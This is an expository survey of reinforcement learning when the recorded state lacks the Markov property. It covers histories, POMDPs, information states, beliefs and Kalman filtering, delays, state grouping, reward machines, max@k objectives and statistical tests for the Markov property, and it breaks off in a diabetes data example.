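# Reinforcement learning without the Markov property: policy gradients, convergence guarantees and the adequacy of Markov models for control

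## The Markov property, histories and states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. At each step, the agent gets an observation from its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. The environment is everything outside the agent, such as the motor and its load for a motor controller, or the user for a chatbot.

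Most of the theory assumes that the agent observes a state with the *Markov property*: given the current state and action, earlier history adds nothing to the prediction of the next state and reward. Write $S_t$ for the state at step $t$, $A_t$ for the action and $R_t$ for the reward which that action earns. Then the property is

$$P(S_{t+1}, R_t \mid S_1, A_1, \dots, S_t, A_t) = P(S_{t+1}, R_t \mid S_t, A_t).$$

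The position and velocity of a cart on a track together have the Markov property, because with the force applied now they determine how the cart moves next. Position alone lacks the property, because a cart moving left through the midpoint gives the same reading as one moving right, and the two can be distinguished only by earlier readings.

The cart is the same in both descriptions. Whether the Markov property holds depends on what we choose to record as the state, and for any process there is a choice that makes it hold.

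### Every process is Markov in its full history

The *history* is everything the agent has observed and done so far. With $Y_t$ for the observation at step $t$,

$$H_t = (Y_1, A_1, Y_2, A_2, \dots, A_{t-1}, Y_t).$$

The next history is the current one with an action and an observation added, $H_{t+1} = (H_t, A_t, Y_{t+1})$. Given $H_t$ and $A_t$, only $Y_{t+1}$ is unknown, and $H_t$ already contains all the earlier information that could help predict it. The full history therefore always has the Markov property, however complex the process is. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2020) build on this fact in *Approximate information state for approximate planning and reinforcement learning*. They treat the environment as a black box with inputs and outputs, use the history as its state, and derive an exact method for finding the best policy.

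They offer that recipe as a standard for comparison, since it is rarely practical to run. With ten possible observations and four actions, there are about $2.6 \times 10^{15}$ different histories by the tenth observation. In a task that never ends, no history ever repeats, so an agent that kept a separate estimate for each one would never use any estimate twice.

The practical question about a control problem is therefore almost always whether the chosen state is good enough, rather than whether the problem itself is Markov.

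### MDPs, POMDPs and non-Markovian decision processes

A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is a decision problem whose observed state has the Markov property. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count. The agent sees the state itself, so $Y_t = S_t$.

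In a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, a Markov state still drives everything, but it is hidden and the agent sees only incomplete or noisy signals of it. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, write the dynamics as

$$P(S_{t+1}, Y_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t),$$

where the agent receives $Y_{t+1}$ and never $S_{t+1}$. The cart with only a position sensor is a POMDP. Its physics is Markov and its readings are not.

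A *non-Markovian decision process* is defined without a hidden state. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (Kar, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) defines one by the probabilities of the next observation, $p_t(\,\cdot \mid Y_1, \dots, Y_t, A_1, \dots, A_t)$, and a reward function, $r_t(Y_1, \dots, Y_t, A_1, \dots, A_t)$, both of which may depend on the whole past. The paper's example is a chatbot whose user types "yes", which can't be understood without the question before it.

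Any POMDP fits this definition, because averaging over the hidden states gives a rule that maps the history to probabilities for the next observation. Conversely, any non-Markovian decision process is trivially a POMDP whose hidden state is the full history. In practice, the two models differ in how much they assume. A POMDP with a modest number of hidden states and fixed laws has structure that an algorithm can exploit. A guarantee for non-Markovian decision processes does not need this structure, so it covers far more cases, including those where history dependence has nothing to do with poor sensors.

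### Policies, returns and values

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In its most general form, it gives a probability $\pi(a \mid h)$ to each action $a$ after each history $h$. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action, and a stochastic policy may spread it over several. A *memoryless policy* chooses using only the current observation.

The *discounted return* from step $t$ adds up the rewards, with later ones counting for less:

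$$G_t = R_t + \gamma R_{t+1} + \gamma^2 R_{t+2} + \cdots$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a third as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$. The agent seeks a policy $\pi$ that maximizes the expected return from the start, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[G_1]$.

The *value* of a history is the return to expect from there on, $V^{\pi}(h) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[G_t \mid H_t = h]$. The action value $Q^{\pi}(h,a)$ is the same expectation when the agent takes action $a$ first and follows the policy afterwards. Values obey a recursion, the Bellman equation:

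$$V^{\pi}(h) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[R_t + \gamma V^{\pi}(H_{t+1}) \mid H_t = h\right].$$

This equation holds for every process because the history is always Markov. In an MDP with a policy that depends only on the current state, that state can replace $h$. If $h$ is replaced by a state without the Markov property, the equation is in general false, which causes most of the trouble with learning methods that rely on it.

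### The switching problem

A small example illustrates these definitions. At every step, the agent receives the same blank observation and picks A or B. It earns $+1$ when the action differs from the previous one and $-1$ when it repeats, and B counts as the action before the first step. The policy is trained and scored on the rewards but does not take them as input. The discount factor is 0.9.

| Policy | Rewards | Return |
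|---|---|---|
| Always A | $+1, -1, -1, \dots$ | $1 - 0.9/(1-0.9) = -8$ |
| Always B | $-1, -1, -1, \dots$ | $-1/(1-0.9) = -10$ |
| Alternate, starting with A | $+1, +1, +1, \dots$ | $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ |

The only deterministic memoryless policies that stay the same over time are to always choose A or to always choose B. Flipping a fair coin at every step earns 0 on average, so randomness helps an agent without memory. It would not help an agent with the full history because, as Sinha and Mahajan point out, some deterministic policy is then at least as good as any stochastic one.

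The switching problem is a special case of a POMDP in Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan's 1994 paper *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*. The POMDP has two hidden states, 1a and 1b, which produce the same observation. Action A leads to 1a and action B to 1b. The reward is $R$ for changing state and $-R$ for staying in the same one. With $R = 1$ and a start in 1b, this is the switching problem, because the hidden state is 1a exactly when the last action was A. The best deterministic memoryless policy has a return of $R - \gamma R/(1-\gamma)$, while an agent that can see the state can get $R/(1-\gamma)$. With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, these returns are $-8$ and $10$.

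### When a summary of history is good enough

Real agents keep a summary. The *agent state* $Z_t$ is whatever the agent carries from step to step, updated from its last value, the last action and the new observation:

$$Z_{t+1} = \phi(Z_t, A_t, Y_{t+1}).$$

The agent state may be the latest observation, a window of the last few observations and actions (known as frame stacking), or the internal activations of a recurrent neural network. *Aliasing* occurs when situations that call for different predictions or actions share one agent state, as with the two carts at the midpoint.

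An agent state that passes two tests is an *information state*. First, it must predict the reward as well as the full history does. Second, it must predict its own next value as well as the full history does. In symbols, there must be a function $\bar r$ and transition probabilities $\bar P$ such that, for every history and action,

$$\mathbb{E}[R_t \mid H_t, A_t] = \bar r(Z_t, A_t),$$

$$P(Z_{t+1} \mid H_t, A_t) = \bar P(Z_{t+1} \mid Z_t, A_t).$$

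Neither test is enough by itself. An agent state that never changes predicts its own next value perfectly, but it is useless in the switching problem because action A earns $+1$ after some histories and $-1$ after others, and the state is the same after all of them. In the cart example, if the reward depends only on how close the cart is to a target, the cart's position predicts the reward exactly but not the next position, which also depends on the velocity.

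Together the two conditions are enough for optimal control. Subramanian and colleagues prove that the best action values depend on the history only through the information state, and in the discounted case they solve

$$Q^*(z,a) = \bar r(z,a) + \gamma \sum_{z'} \bar P(z' \mid z,a) \max_{a'} Q^*(z',a').$$

A policy that takes the action with the highest $Q^*$ does as well as the best policy that uses the entire history. For a task of fixed length, the proof is by backward induction from the end, where all values are zero. Suppose the values at step $t+1$ depend only on $Z_{t+1}$. The value of an action at step $t$ is then its expected reward plus the expectation of some function of $Z_{t+1}$. By the first condition, the expected reward depends only on $Z_t$ and the action, and by the second, so does the other term. The values at step $t$ therefore depend only on $Z_t$.

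In the switching problem the last action is an information state, because comparing it with the new action gives the reward, and the new action is the next value of the agent state. Solving the equation above gives switching a value of $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$ and repeating once before switching again a value of $-1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8$. An agent that remembers only its last action, which takes one bit, can therefore get the full return of 10.

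It is often easier to check whether an agent state predicts the next *observation* as well as the history does. If it does, the second condition follows, because the update uses only the old agent state, the action and that observation. But this condition is stronger than control requires. For example, a robot's camera image might include a television showing random pictures that affect neither the robot's movements nor its reward. An agent state that leaves out the television can still be an information state, even though it cannot predict the next image.

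A finite window, probably the most common agent state in practice, comes with no such assurance. Sinha and Mahajan use it as their simple example of an agent state that can fail the conditions. With noisy sensors, a reading from just outside the window may contain information about the hidden state that the readings inside it do not. When the conditions fail, the resulting loss of return can still be very small.

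### Beliefs and the Kalman filter

For a POMDP with known probabilities there is a standard information state, the *belief*: the probability of each hidden state given the history, $b_t(s) = P(S_t = s \mid H_t)$. After action $a$ and observation $y$, Bayes' rule updates it to

$$b_{t+1}(s') = \frac{\sum_{s} b_t(s)\, P(s', y \mid s, a)}{\sum_{s''} \sum_{s} b_t(s)\, P(s'', y \mid s, a)}.$$

Suppose a machine is either sound or worn, and the agent sees only the parts it makes. A sound machine wears out with probability 0.1 per step. Each part is defective with probability 0.5 if the machine is worn and 0.1 if it is sound. If the agent's belief that the machine is worn is 0.2, it rises to $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.28$ before the next part appears. If that part is defective, the belief rises to $0.14/(0.14 + 0.072)$, or about 0.66.

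The belief passes both tests. Averaging $r(s,a)$ over it gives the expected reward. The belief and the action also determine the probability of each next observation, and therefore of each next belief. A POMDP is thus an MDP whose states are beliefs, a result that goes back to the control theorist Karl Johan Åström in 1965. But updating the belief requires the transition and observation probabilities, which an agent learning from experience does not have.

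Some problems have an information state that avoids this. In a variant of the machine example, the agent learns the machine's condition only by stopping to inspect it. Subramanian and colleagues note that the machine's condition after the last inspection or repair and the number of steps since then are together sufficient. The agent can track both without knowing how fast the machine wears, so an ordinary learning algorithm can use them as its state.

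The Kalman filter covers a case that control engineers meet constantly. The hidden state evolves linearly, $S_{t+1} = F S_t + G A_t + \text{noise}$, the sensor is linear too, $Y_t = C S_t + \text{noise}$, all noise is Gaussian, and the cost is quadratic in state and action. The information state is the estimate $\hat S_t = \mathbb{E}[S_t \mid H_t]$, which the filter updates by

$$\hat S_{t+1} = F\hat S_t + G A_t + K_{t+1}\left(Y_{t+1} - C(F\hat S_t + G A_t)\right).$$

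The filter predicts the next state, then corrects the prediction in proportion to the difference between the actual and predicted observations, with the gain $K_{t+1}$ setting the size of the correction. The full belief here is a Gaussian with a mean and a covariance. The mean alone is enough for choosing actions because the covariance changes over time in a way that doesn't depend on the observations or actions, and its contribution to the expected cost is the same whatever the agent does.

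### Four terms from learning

An agent that does not know the probabilities has to learn from the rewards it collects. It can do this by using a policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network, and improving them directly. The *policy gradient*, $\nabla_\theta J(\theta)$, is the derivative of the expected return $J(\theta)$ with respect to those parameters. The term also refers to methods that estimate this derivative from experience and use it to change the parameters in small steps that increase the expected return.

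A *critic* is a learned estimate of future return, say $\hat V(z)$, used to judge actions during training. When an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, the update makes that action more likely. The finished policy runs without the critic.

*Bootstrapping* replaces the later part of an observed return with the critic's estimate, so the target is $R_t + \gamma \hat V(Z_{t+1})$ instead of $R_t + \gamma R_{t+1} + \gamma^2 R_{t+2} + \cdots$. The agent can then learn without waiting for the rest of the rewards, and the target is usually less noisy. The new target has the same form as the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, with the agent state in place of the history.

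*Q-learning* keeps an estimate $Q(z,a)$ for each agent state and action. The agent favours the action with the highest estimate, so there is no separate policy. After every step, the algorithm moves the estimate for the state and action just visited a little towards $R_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(Z_{t+1}, a')$. This target includes the algorithm's own estimate for the next agent state, so Q-learning bootstraps at every step.

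## How control problems lose the Markov property

A control problem loses the Markov property when the recorded state leaves out something that affects what happens next. The table lists the usual causes. In principle, adding information to the state can restore the property in every case, but the amount needed ranges from one bit to the full contents of another agent's memory.

| Cause | What the state leaves out | Addition that restores the property |
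|---|---|---|
| Missing sensor | A quantity such as velocity | The sensor, or a few exact past readings |
| Noisy sensor | The true value behind the reading | The belief |
| Time-correlated noise | The current level of the disturbance | Past readings and actions |
| Delay | The effect of recent actions | The list of those actions |
| Grouping or rounding | The exact state within the group | Finer groups, or time spent in the group |
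| Non-exponential waiting times | The time already waited | A clock |
| Wear or fatigue | Accumulated damage | A running total of past load |
| Other agents that learn | What they have learned so far | Their parameters or memory |
| Rewards that depend on the past | Progress on the task | A record of the relevant events |

### A hidden disturbance

Suppose a drone measures its speed $x_t$ exactly but has no wind sensor. At each step, the wind adds a push $z_t$ and the controller adds $u_t$:

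$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + z_t + u_t, \qquad z_{t+1} = b z_t + w_t.$$

The drone keeps a share $a$ of its speed from one step to the next, a share $b$ of the wind persists, and $w_t$ is noise that is independent from step to step. If $b = 0$, the wind is also independent from step to step, and the speed has the Markov property by itself. Otherwise the wind is time-correlated noise, and the current speed is not enough to predict the next one.

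We can remove the wind from the equations. The first equation, taken one step earlier, gives $z_{t-1} = x_t - a x_{t-1} - u_{t-1}$. Since $z_t = b z_{t-1} + w_{t-1}$, substituting into the first equation gives

$$x_{t+1} = (a+b)\,x_t - ab\,x_{t-1} + u_t - b\,u_{t-1} + w_{t-1}.$$

The noise $w_{t-1}$ has not affected any speed up to $x_t$, so the history does not help predict it. The last two speeds and the previous action therefore predict the next speed as well as the full history does.

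For example, let $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.8$, with no control. Take two drones that both have speed 1 now. The first was at rest one step ago, so the wind must have pushed it by 1, and its expected next speed is $0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7$. The second already had speed 1 then, so the wind pushed it by only 0.1, and its expected next speed is $0.9 + 0.08 = 0.98$.

The agent only has to store two readings and an action instead of one reading. It does not need to know $a$ or $b$, because it can learn the combined equation from data. If the disturbance depends on its own last $p$ values instead of one, the same substitution gives an equation with $p+1$ readings and $p$ past actions.

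### Why measurement noise makes every finite window inexact

The substitution works only because the drone measures its speed exactly. Suppose instead that the sensor adds an independent error, so that the agent sees $y_t = x_t + v_t$. To keep the algebra short, let the hidden value drift at random without any control, $x_{t+1} = x_t + w_t$. Then

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + w_t + v_{t+1} - v_t.$$

The error $v_t$ is part of the current reading and also affects the change to the next one. To predict the next reading, the agent should therefore estimate $v_t$, and the previous reading helps with that. But the previous reading has its own error, which the reading before it helps estimate, and so on back to the first reading.

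The Kalman filter gives the best weight for each reading. When $w_t$ and $v_t$ are Gaussian with equal variance, the filter settles down to

$$\hat x_t = 0.618\,y_t + 0.236\,y_{t-1} + 0.090\,y_{t-2} + 0.034\,y_{t-3} + \cdots$$

Each reading has 0.382 times the weight of the one taken just after it. No weight is zero, so every finite window leaves out some information, although the reading from ten steps back has a weight of only 0.00004. Old readings matter more when the sensor is worse. If the variance of the sensor's error is 100 times that of the drift, the newest reading has a weight of 0.095 and the one from ten steps back has a weight of 0.035.

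The exact remedy is to track the belief, which takes one number per hidden state and a model to update it. A finite window of recent history is simpler to maintain. *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (Kara and Yüksel, 2024), a review of control with noisy measurements, shows that such a window can be nearly optimal under *filter stability*, which means that the belief depends less and less on its starting point as new observations arrive.

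Spoken dialogue has the same difficulty. Carnegie Mellon University's Let's Go system gave callers bus times in Pittsburgh over the telephone, and its speech recognizer often got their words wrong. The hidden variable was the stop the caller had in mind. Two poor recognitions of the same name are better evidence than either alone, so a system that responds only to the latest one discards information. Keeping a probability for every stop would restore the Markov property if the caller's goal and the recognizer's errors were all that mattered.

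### Memory kernels in continuous time

Statistical physics has a general account of what happens when a model leaves variables out, named after Hajime Mori and Robert Zwanzig. *Model Reduction with Memory and the Machine Learning of Dynamical Systems* (2018) introduces it with a linear system. Let $x$ be the observed part and $z$ the unobserved part:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = A_{11}x + A_{12}z, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = A_{21}x + A_{22}z.$$

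Solving the second equation for $z$ and substituting into the first gives

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = A_{11}x(t) + \int_0^t K(\tau)\,x(t-\tau)\,d\tau + A_{12}\,e^{A_{22}t}z(0).$$

The first term depends only on the present. The integral adds up past values of $x$, weighted by the *memory kernel* $K(\tau) = A_{12}\,e^{A_{22}\tau}A_{21}$. The last term comes from the unknown starting value of $z$, and modellers usually treat this term as noise.

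The integral is the delayed effect of $x$ on itself through $z$. A drone does not change the wind, so $A_{21} = 0$ and the memory kernel is zero. The drone's speed still lacks the Markov property because the noise is correlated over time.

Nor does a long memory kernel always require a long window. *Partial Observation of Linear Systems with the Mori-Zwanzig Formalism* (2026) uses the harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on a spring, as its example. If we observe only the position of an oscillator without friction, the equation becomes

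$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\omega^2\int_0^t x(s)\,ds + z(0),$$

where $\omega$ sets the speed of the oscillation and $z(0)$ is the initial velocity. The kernel never fades, so the whole past counts equally. Yet two exact positions a short time apart reveal the velocity, and then no earlier history is needed.

The kernel is also harder to estimate when fewer variables are observed, because it then has to account for more of the dynamics. *Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data* (2026) warns that a description with few variables tends to miss some of a molecule's slow motions, which makes it hard to find a kernel that gives accurate statistics.

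### Delay

Sensors, actuators and communication links all take time. If observations arrive $\Delta$ steps late, the agent at step $t$ knows the state $S_{t-\Delta}$ but has not yet seen what its later actions did. Adding those actions restores the Markov property:

$$X_t = (S_{t-\Delta}, A_{t-\Delta}, \dots, A_{t-1}).$$

The same construction works when actions take $\Delta$ steps to have an effect, as *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains.

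The number of augmented states grows exponentially with the delay. With four actions and a five-step delay, each original state splits into $4^5 = 1{,}024$ augmented states, so a problem with 100 states becomes one with 102,400. With a ten-step delay, it would have about 105 million.

When observations sometimes go missing, the agent must also keep track of how old the last one is. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (2023) uses the last state seen and the actions and number of steps since then. With four actions and gaps of zero to five steps, there are $1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1{,}024 = 1{,}365$ such combinations for each last-seen state.

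Ignoring even a short delay can ruin learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (2020) includes a simulated task in which every action takes effect one step late. Soft actor-critic, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, got nearly random results when its input was only the ordinary observations. It learned the task when the input also included past actions.

Many augmented states are redundant, however. On an open grid, a robot reaches the same square by going north then east as by going east then north. *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback* (Lee, Kim and Han, 2026) merges augmented states that imply the same belief about the current state. If the dynamics are deterministic, the last observed state and the actions since then determine the current state, so the merged problem has no more states than the one without delay.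 The 102,400 states become at most 100 again, and the best policy does equally well. With random dynamics, exact matches are rare, but the agent can merge augmented states that imply similar beliefs, at some loss of return. In both cases, it needs to know or learn the dynamics to tell which states to merge.

### Grouped and rounded states

Designers often make a problem smaller by treating several states as one. The grouped process keeps the Markov property, whatever the starting distribution, exactly when it satisfies a condition called *lumpability*, which *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) takes from the mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell. Any two states $s$ and $s'$ in the same group must have the same probability of moving to each group $G$:

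$$P(S_{t+1} \in G \mid S_t = s) = P(S_{t+1} \in G \mid S_t = s').$$

In a decision problem, it is enough that this holds for every action and that the states in each group have the same expected reward for each action. Each group is then an information state.

Kemeny and Snell's example is the weather in the Land of Oz, where tomorrow's weather depends only on today's:

| Today | Rain tomorrow | Sun tomorrow | Snow tomorrow |
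|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Sun | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Snow | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Grouping rain and snow as "bad weather" preserves the Markov property, because each leads to more bad weather with probability 3/4. If we instead group rain and sun as "no snow", the process is no longer Markov, because the probability of snow the next day is 1/4 after rain and 1/2 after sun.

Under the second grouping, the chance of snow the next day depends on how long ago it last snowed. The first day without snow is equally likely to be rainy or sunny, so the chance of snow the next day is $(1/4 + 1/2)/2 = 0.375$. If a second day without snow follows, it is rainy with probability 0.8, since sun never follows sun, and the chance of snow falls to 0.3. After a third, it is about 0.32. Counting the days since the last snow would restore the Markov property, but here it is simpler to separate rain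 from sun again.

Using a longer window of past groups rarely fixes a bad grouping completely. According to *Higher-Order Kullback-Leibler Aggregation of Markov Chains* (2016), there is rarely a fixed $k$ for which the last $k$ groups predict the next one as well as the full history does.

Rounding a continuous measurement groups states in the same way. Suppose a cart moves right by 0.3 metres per step and the agent records only which one-metre cell it is in. The cart enters each cell within 0.3 metres of the left edge, so it always leaves on the third or fourth step after entering, but a Markov model fitted to the cells would give it a 30% chance of leaving at every step. Smaller cells reduce the error, but halving their width in a system with six measurements multiplies the number of cells by $2^6 = 64$. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian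 Environments* (Kara and Yüksel, 2024) treats such rounding as a source of non-Markov behaviour even when the original continuous state is fully observed, and proves that Q-learning can still converge.

### Waiting times

The cart's time in each cell is a special case of a broader problem. A process that stays in one state for a random time and then moves on is Markov in continuous time only if the waiting time $T$ has an exponential distribution. That distribution has no memory:

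$$P(T > s + t \mid T > s) = P(T > t).$$

The time since the last customer arrived doesn't help predict the next arrival if waiting times are exponential, but it is almost all you need if a bus brings customers every ten minutes. In *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments*, Chandak, Shah and colleagues (2022) argue that the Markov models people use are approximations in most situations. One of their examples is a queue where the times between arrivals are assumed to be exponential for convenience.

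The state is missing the time already waited, which a clock can record. One clock adds few states, but every process under way needs its own. If three machines are under repair, each repair takes exactly ten minutes and the controller acts once a minute, then "three machines under repair" splits into $10^3 = 1{,}000$ states.

### Wear, friction and tolerance

Wear can build up over thousands of steps, too many for a practical window of recent history to cover. If each action $u_t$ damages a machine in proportion to the action's magnitude, damage follows $D_{t+1} = D_t + c|u_t|$. A single running total then tracks all the damage, including the part caused before a window of the last 100 actions. When damage is partly random, the total is only an estimate, and the agent needs inspections or a belief over damage levels to account for the error.

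Friction is a common source of history dependence in process control. Control valves in chemical plants can stick until the control signal has changed enough to move them, so the same signal can leave a valve at two different openings, depending on whether the signal was rising or falling. The missing variable is the valve's actual opening, and the remedy is to measure it with a position sensor.

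In medicine, the variable missing from the state is often the body's tolerance to a drug. Nitroglycerin patches, which treat the chest pain of angina, lose much of their effect when patients wear them around the clock, so the standard schedule includes 10 to 12 hours a day without a patch. A treatment policy based only on current symptoms cannot account for whether a patient has become tolerant. A record of the hours of recent exposure would supply most of the missing information, though only approximately, because tolerance differs between patients.

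### Other agents that learn

If another agent follows a fixed policy that depends only on the current state, the learner can treat that agent as part of the environment, and the Markov property still holds. If the other agent also learns, its response to the same state changes with experience, part of which comes from the learner's own actions.

For example, suppose a rock-paper-scissors opponent always plays the move that beats your most frequent move so far. Including the number of times you have played each move in the state restores the Markov property. After 100 rounds there are 5,151 possible sets of these three counts, which is manageable, compared with $3^{100}$ possible sequences of your moves.

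If an opponent trains a neural network, the state must also include all of the network's parameters and any stored data that will affect their next update in order to be Markov. The agent can rarely observe these, and even if it could, there would be far too many to use as a state. In the multi-agent part of their Q-learning paper, Kara and Yüksel instead let each agent treat its own limited information as a Markov state. This can lead to a "subjective" equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is a good response according to its own simplified model of the others.

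### Rewards that depend on the past

The reward can also depend on history, even when the physical state is fully observed and has Markov dynamics. In *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), a robot must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. Reaching the office earns a reward of 1 if the robot has already picked up coffee and 0 otherwise, so its location alone does not determine the reward.

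A *reward machine* supplies the missing memory. It has a finite number of states and moves between them when certain events occur, such as "coffee picked up" or "decoration broken". Its current state determines which reward function applies. If $S$ is the set of environment states and $U$ the set of machine states, the problem is an MDP on the pairs $S \times U$, and ordinary algorithms apply. The coffee task needs two machine states while it is running, one for before the agent picks up the coffee and one for after, so the MDP has twice as many states as the environment.

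A finite reward machine cannot keep an unlimited count, such as how many times a robot has visited a room. Ordinary reward machines also output fixed numbers, so *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends them to noisy rewards. Its example is a miner who must find equipment, then gold or platinum, and is paid only on reaching the market.

A fairness objective can also depend on history, because who it is fair to serve next may depend on who was served before. A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads a sequence one item at a time. For a fairness score with finitely many values, *Remembering to Be Fair* (2023) proves that a finite memory can make the score Markov exactly when, for each value, a finite automaton can recognize the histories that lead to it.

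### Regular decision processes

In a *regular decision process*, a finite automaton reads the actions and observations, and its current state determines the probabilities of the next observation as well as the reward. *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* (Deb, Cipollone and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a T-shaped maze. A signal at the start shows whether the goal will be up or down at the far end of a corridor, and the corridor's cells all look the same.

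No fixed window is always enough, because the agent can walk back and forth until the signal drops out of the window. But a single bit of memory is enough to store the goal position, which doubles the maze's 13 cells to 26 combinations of cell and goal position, not counting a counter for the time step.

Finding out from data which memory a process needs can be much harder. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) gives the example of a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after every late delivery. The planner can never learn from the records whether lateness carries over into the next period, because no shipments are sent on that route in that period.

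The same can happen even if the data cover every state of the automaton. In Murjani and Patel's version of the T-maze, the agent can wait, which produces a random observation, or run to the end, which reveals the remembered signal. An agent that always waits enters each of the two memory states half the time, yet its data fit models with and without memory equally well, no matter how much it collects. Running to the end can distinguish the two models. Their algorithm takes two candidate models and the data-collecting policy, and either proves that the policy can't distinguish the models or finds an action that would.

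### Scoring the best of several attempts

Even in an ordinary MDP with Markov rewards, the best policy may need history if the objective is not the expected sum of rewards. Language models that write programs or prove theorems often make several attempts, and the evaluation may count only the best one. With $k$ attempts, this objective is called max@k. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026) analyse the case where the agent makes its attempts one after another and can remember the earlier ones, in *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning*.

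Their example has two attempts and two actions. The safe action pays 1/2, except that it fails and pays nothing with a small probability $\varepsilon$. The risky action pays 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing. A policy that knows only the current state and the number of the attempt does best to play each action once, for an expected best result of

$$\frac14 + \frac34 \cdot \frac{1-\varepsilon}{2} = \frac58 - \frac{3\varepsilon}{8}.$$

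A policy with memory can play safe first, then take the risk only if the safe action paid, and otherwise play safe again. Its expected best result is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\frac58 + \varepsilon\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2} = \frac58 - \frac{\varepsilon}{8} - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two policies get 0.5875 and 0.6075. The advantage of memory can be much larger. Poiani and colleagues prove that in some problems with many attempts, the best policy with memory scores about 1.24 times as much as the best memoryless policy.

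The agent can replace the full history with the current state, its place in the sequence of steps and attempts, the best return from earlier attempts and the return so far in the current attempt. The best earlier return determines how much the agent can lose by taking a risk, and the current return determines how much a success would be worth. Leaving out either return lowers the score in some problems.

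These two numbers can take many values. If an attempt has 20 steps and step $h$ gives a reward of either 0 or $2^{-h}$, there are $2^{20}$ possible returns, more than a million. Rounding every reward to a grid of width 0.001 reduces this to about 20,000 and lowers the resulting policy's expected best return by at most $2 \times 0.001 \times 20 = 0.04$. Some such approximation is hard to avoid, because Poiani and colleagues prove that exact planning is NP-hard. The number of samples needed to learn a near-optimal policy also grows in proportion to the number of attempts.

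## Testing whether data are Markov

Designers can test whether their chosen state is Markov by looking for violations in recorded data. The property fails if past observations and actions help predict the next observation even when the current observation and action are known. The observation can include the reward, so that the same test covers rewards too.

For the drone in a hidden wind, with $a = 0.9$, $b = 0.8$ and no control, using the previous speed as well as the current one reduces the mean squared error of the best linear prediction by 52%.

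With real data, the best prediction has to be learned, and a model that fits the effect of the current observation poorly can make earlier observations look useful. Suppose the next observation depends on the square of the current one, but the model fits a straight line. The model's errors will still depend on the current observation. Earlier observations are correlated with the current one, so they may help predict those errors even though the process is Markov.

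### The forward-backward test

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, deal with this problem by predicting in both directions. Write $X_t = (Y_t, A_t)$. A forward model predicts the next observation from $X_t$, and a backward model predicts $X_{t-1}$ from $X_t$. If the process is Markov, the errors of the two models are uncorrelated. The test has five steps:

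1. Split the recorded runs into three groups. For each group, train both models on the other two, so that no model is judged on its own training data.
2. Draw 100 random pairs of frequencies $(\mu, \nu)$ and convert the data into the waves $e^{i\mu \cdot Y}$ and $e^{i\nu \cdot X}$. The averages of such waves determine a whole distribution, so the test can detect changes in spread as well as in the mean.
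3. Train random forests, which average many decision trees, to predict the waves. Call the forward prediction $\hat\varphi$ and the backward prediction $\hat\psi$.
4. Multiply the forward and backward errors and average over the data:

$$\Gamma(q,\mu,\nu) = \text{average of } \left(e^{i\mu \cdot Y_{t+q+1}} - \hat\varphi(\mu \mid X_{t+q})\right)\left(e^{i\nu \cdot X_{t-1}} - \hat\psi(\nu \mid X_t)\right).$$

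5. Repeat for gaps $q$ from 0 to 8, take the largest result and compare it with a simulated threshold that Markov data would exceed only, say, 5% of the time.

For Markov data, the expected product is zero if either model is exactly right. If both are slightly wrong, the bias is roughly the product of their errors, so two errors of 10% leave a bias of about 1%. The guarantee for the backward model also requires the actions in the data to depend only on the current state.

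To choose how much history to use, Shi and colleagues apply the test to the latest observation, then to the last two observations with the action between them, and so on. They stop at the first length for which the test does not reject the Markov property. If it rejects the property at every length up to a chosen maximum, they conclude that the problem is a POMDP.

They tested the method on a problem in which an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors. Each sound indicates the correct door with probability 0.7. After one sound from the left, the next comes from the left with probability 0.58, but after three in a row the probability is 0.67. Older sounds always add some information, so no finite window of past steps makes the data Markov. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the test rejected windows of one to ten steps in well over half of the simulations in almost all settings. When the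 observation included the tiger's true location, the test rejected at about the chosen false-alarm rate.

### Four hours of history for diabetes

The main real-data example uses eight weeks of records from six people with type 1 diabetes. The observation is the past hour's average blood glucose, carbohydrate intake and exercise, and the action is the insulin dose. The table gives p-values, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the state were Markov. *Testing for the Markov Property in Time Series* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2023) replaces the forests in the test with neural networks that predict whole distributions, and the table includes p-values from this later version too. The last column is the return that Shi and colleagues estimated for a policy trained on each length of history.

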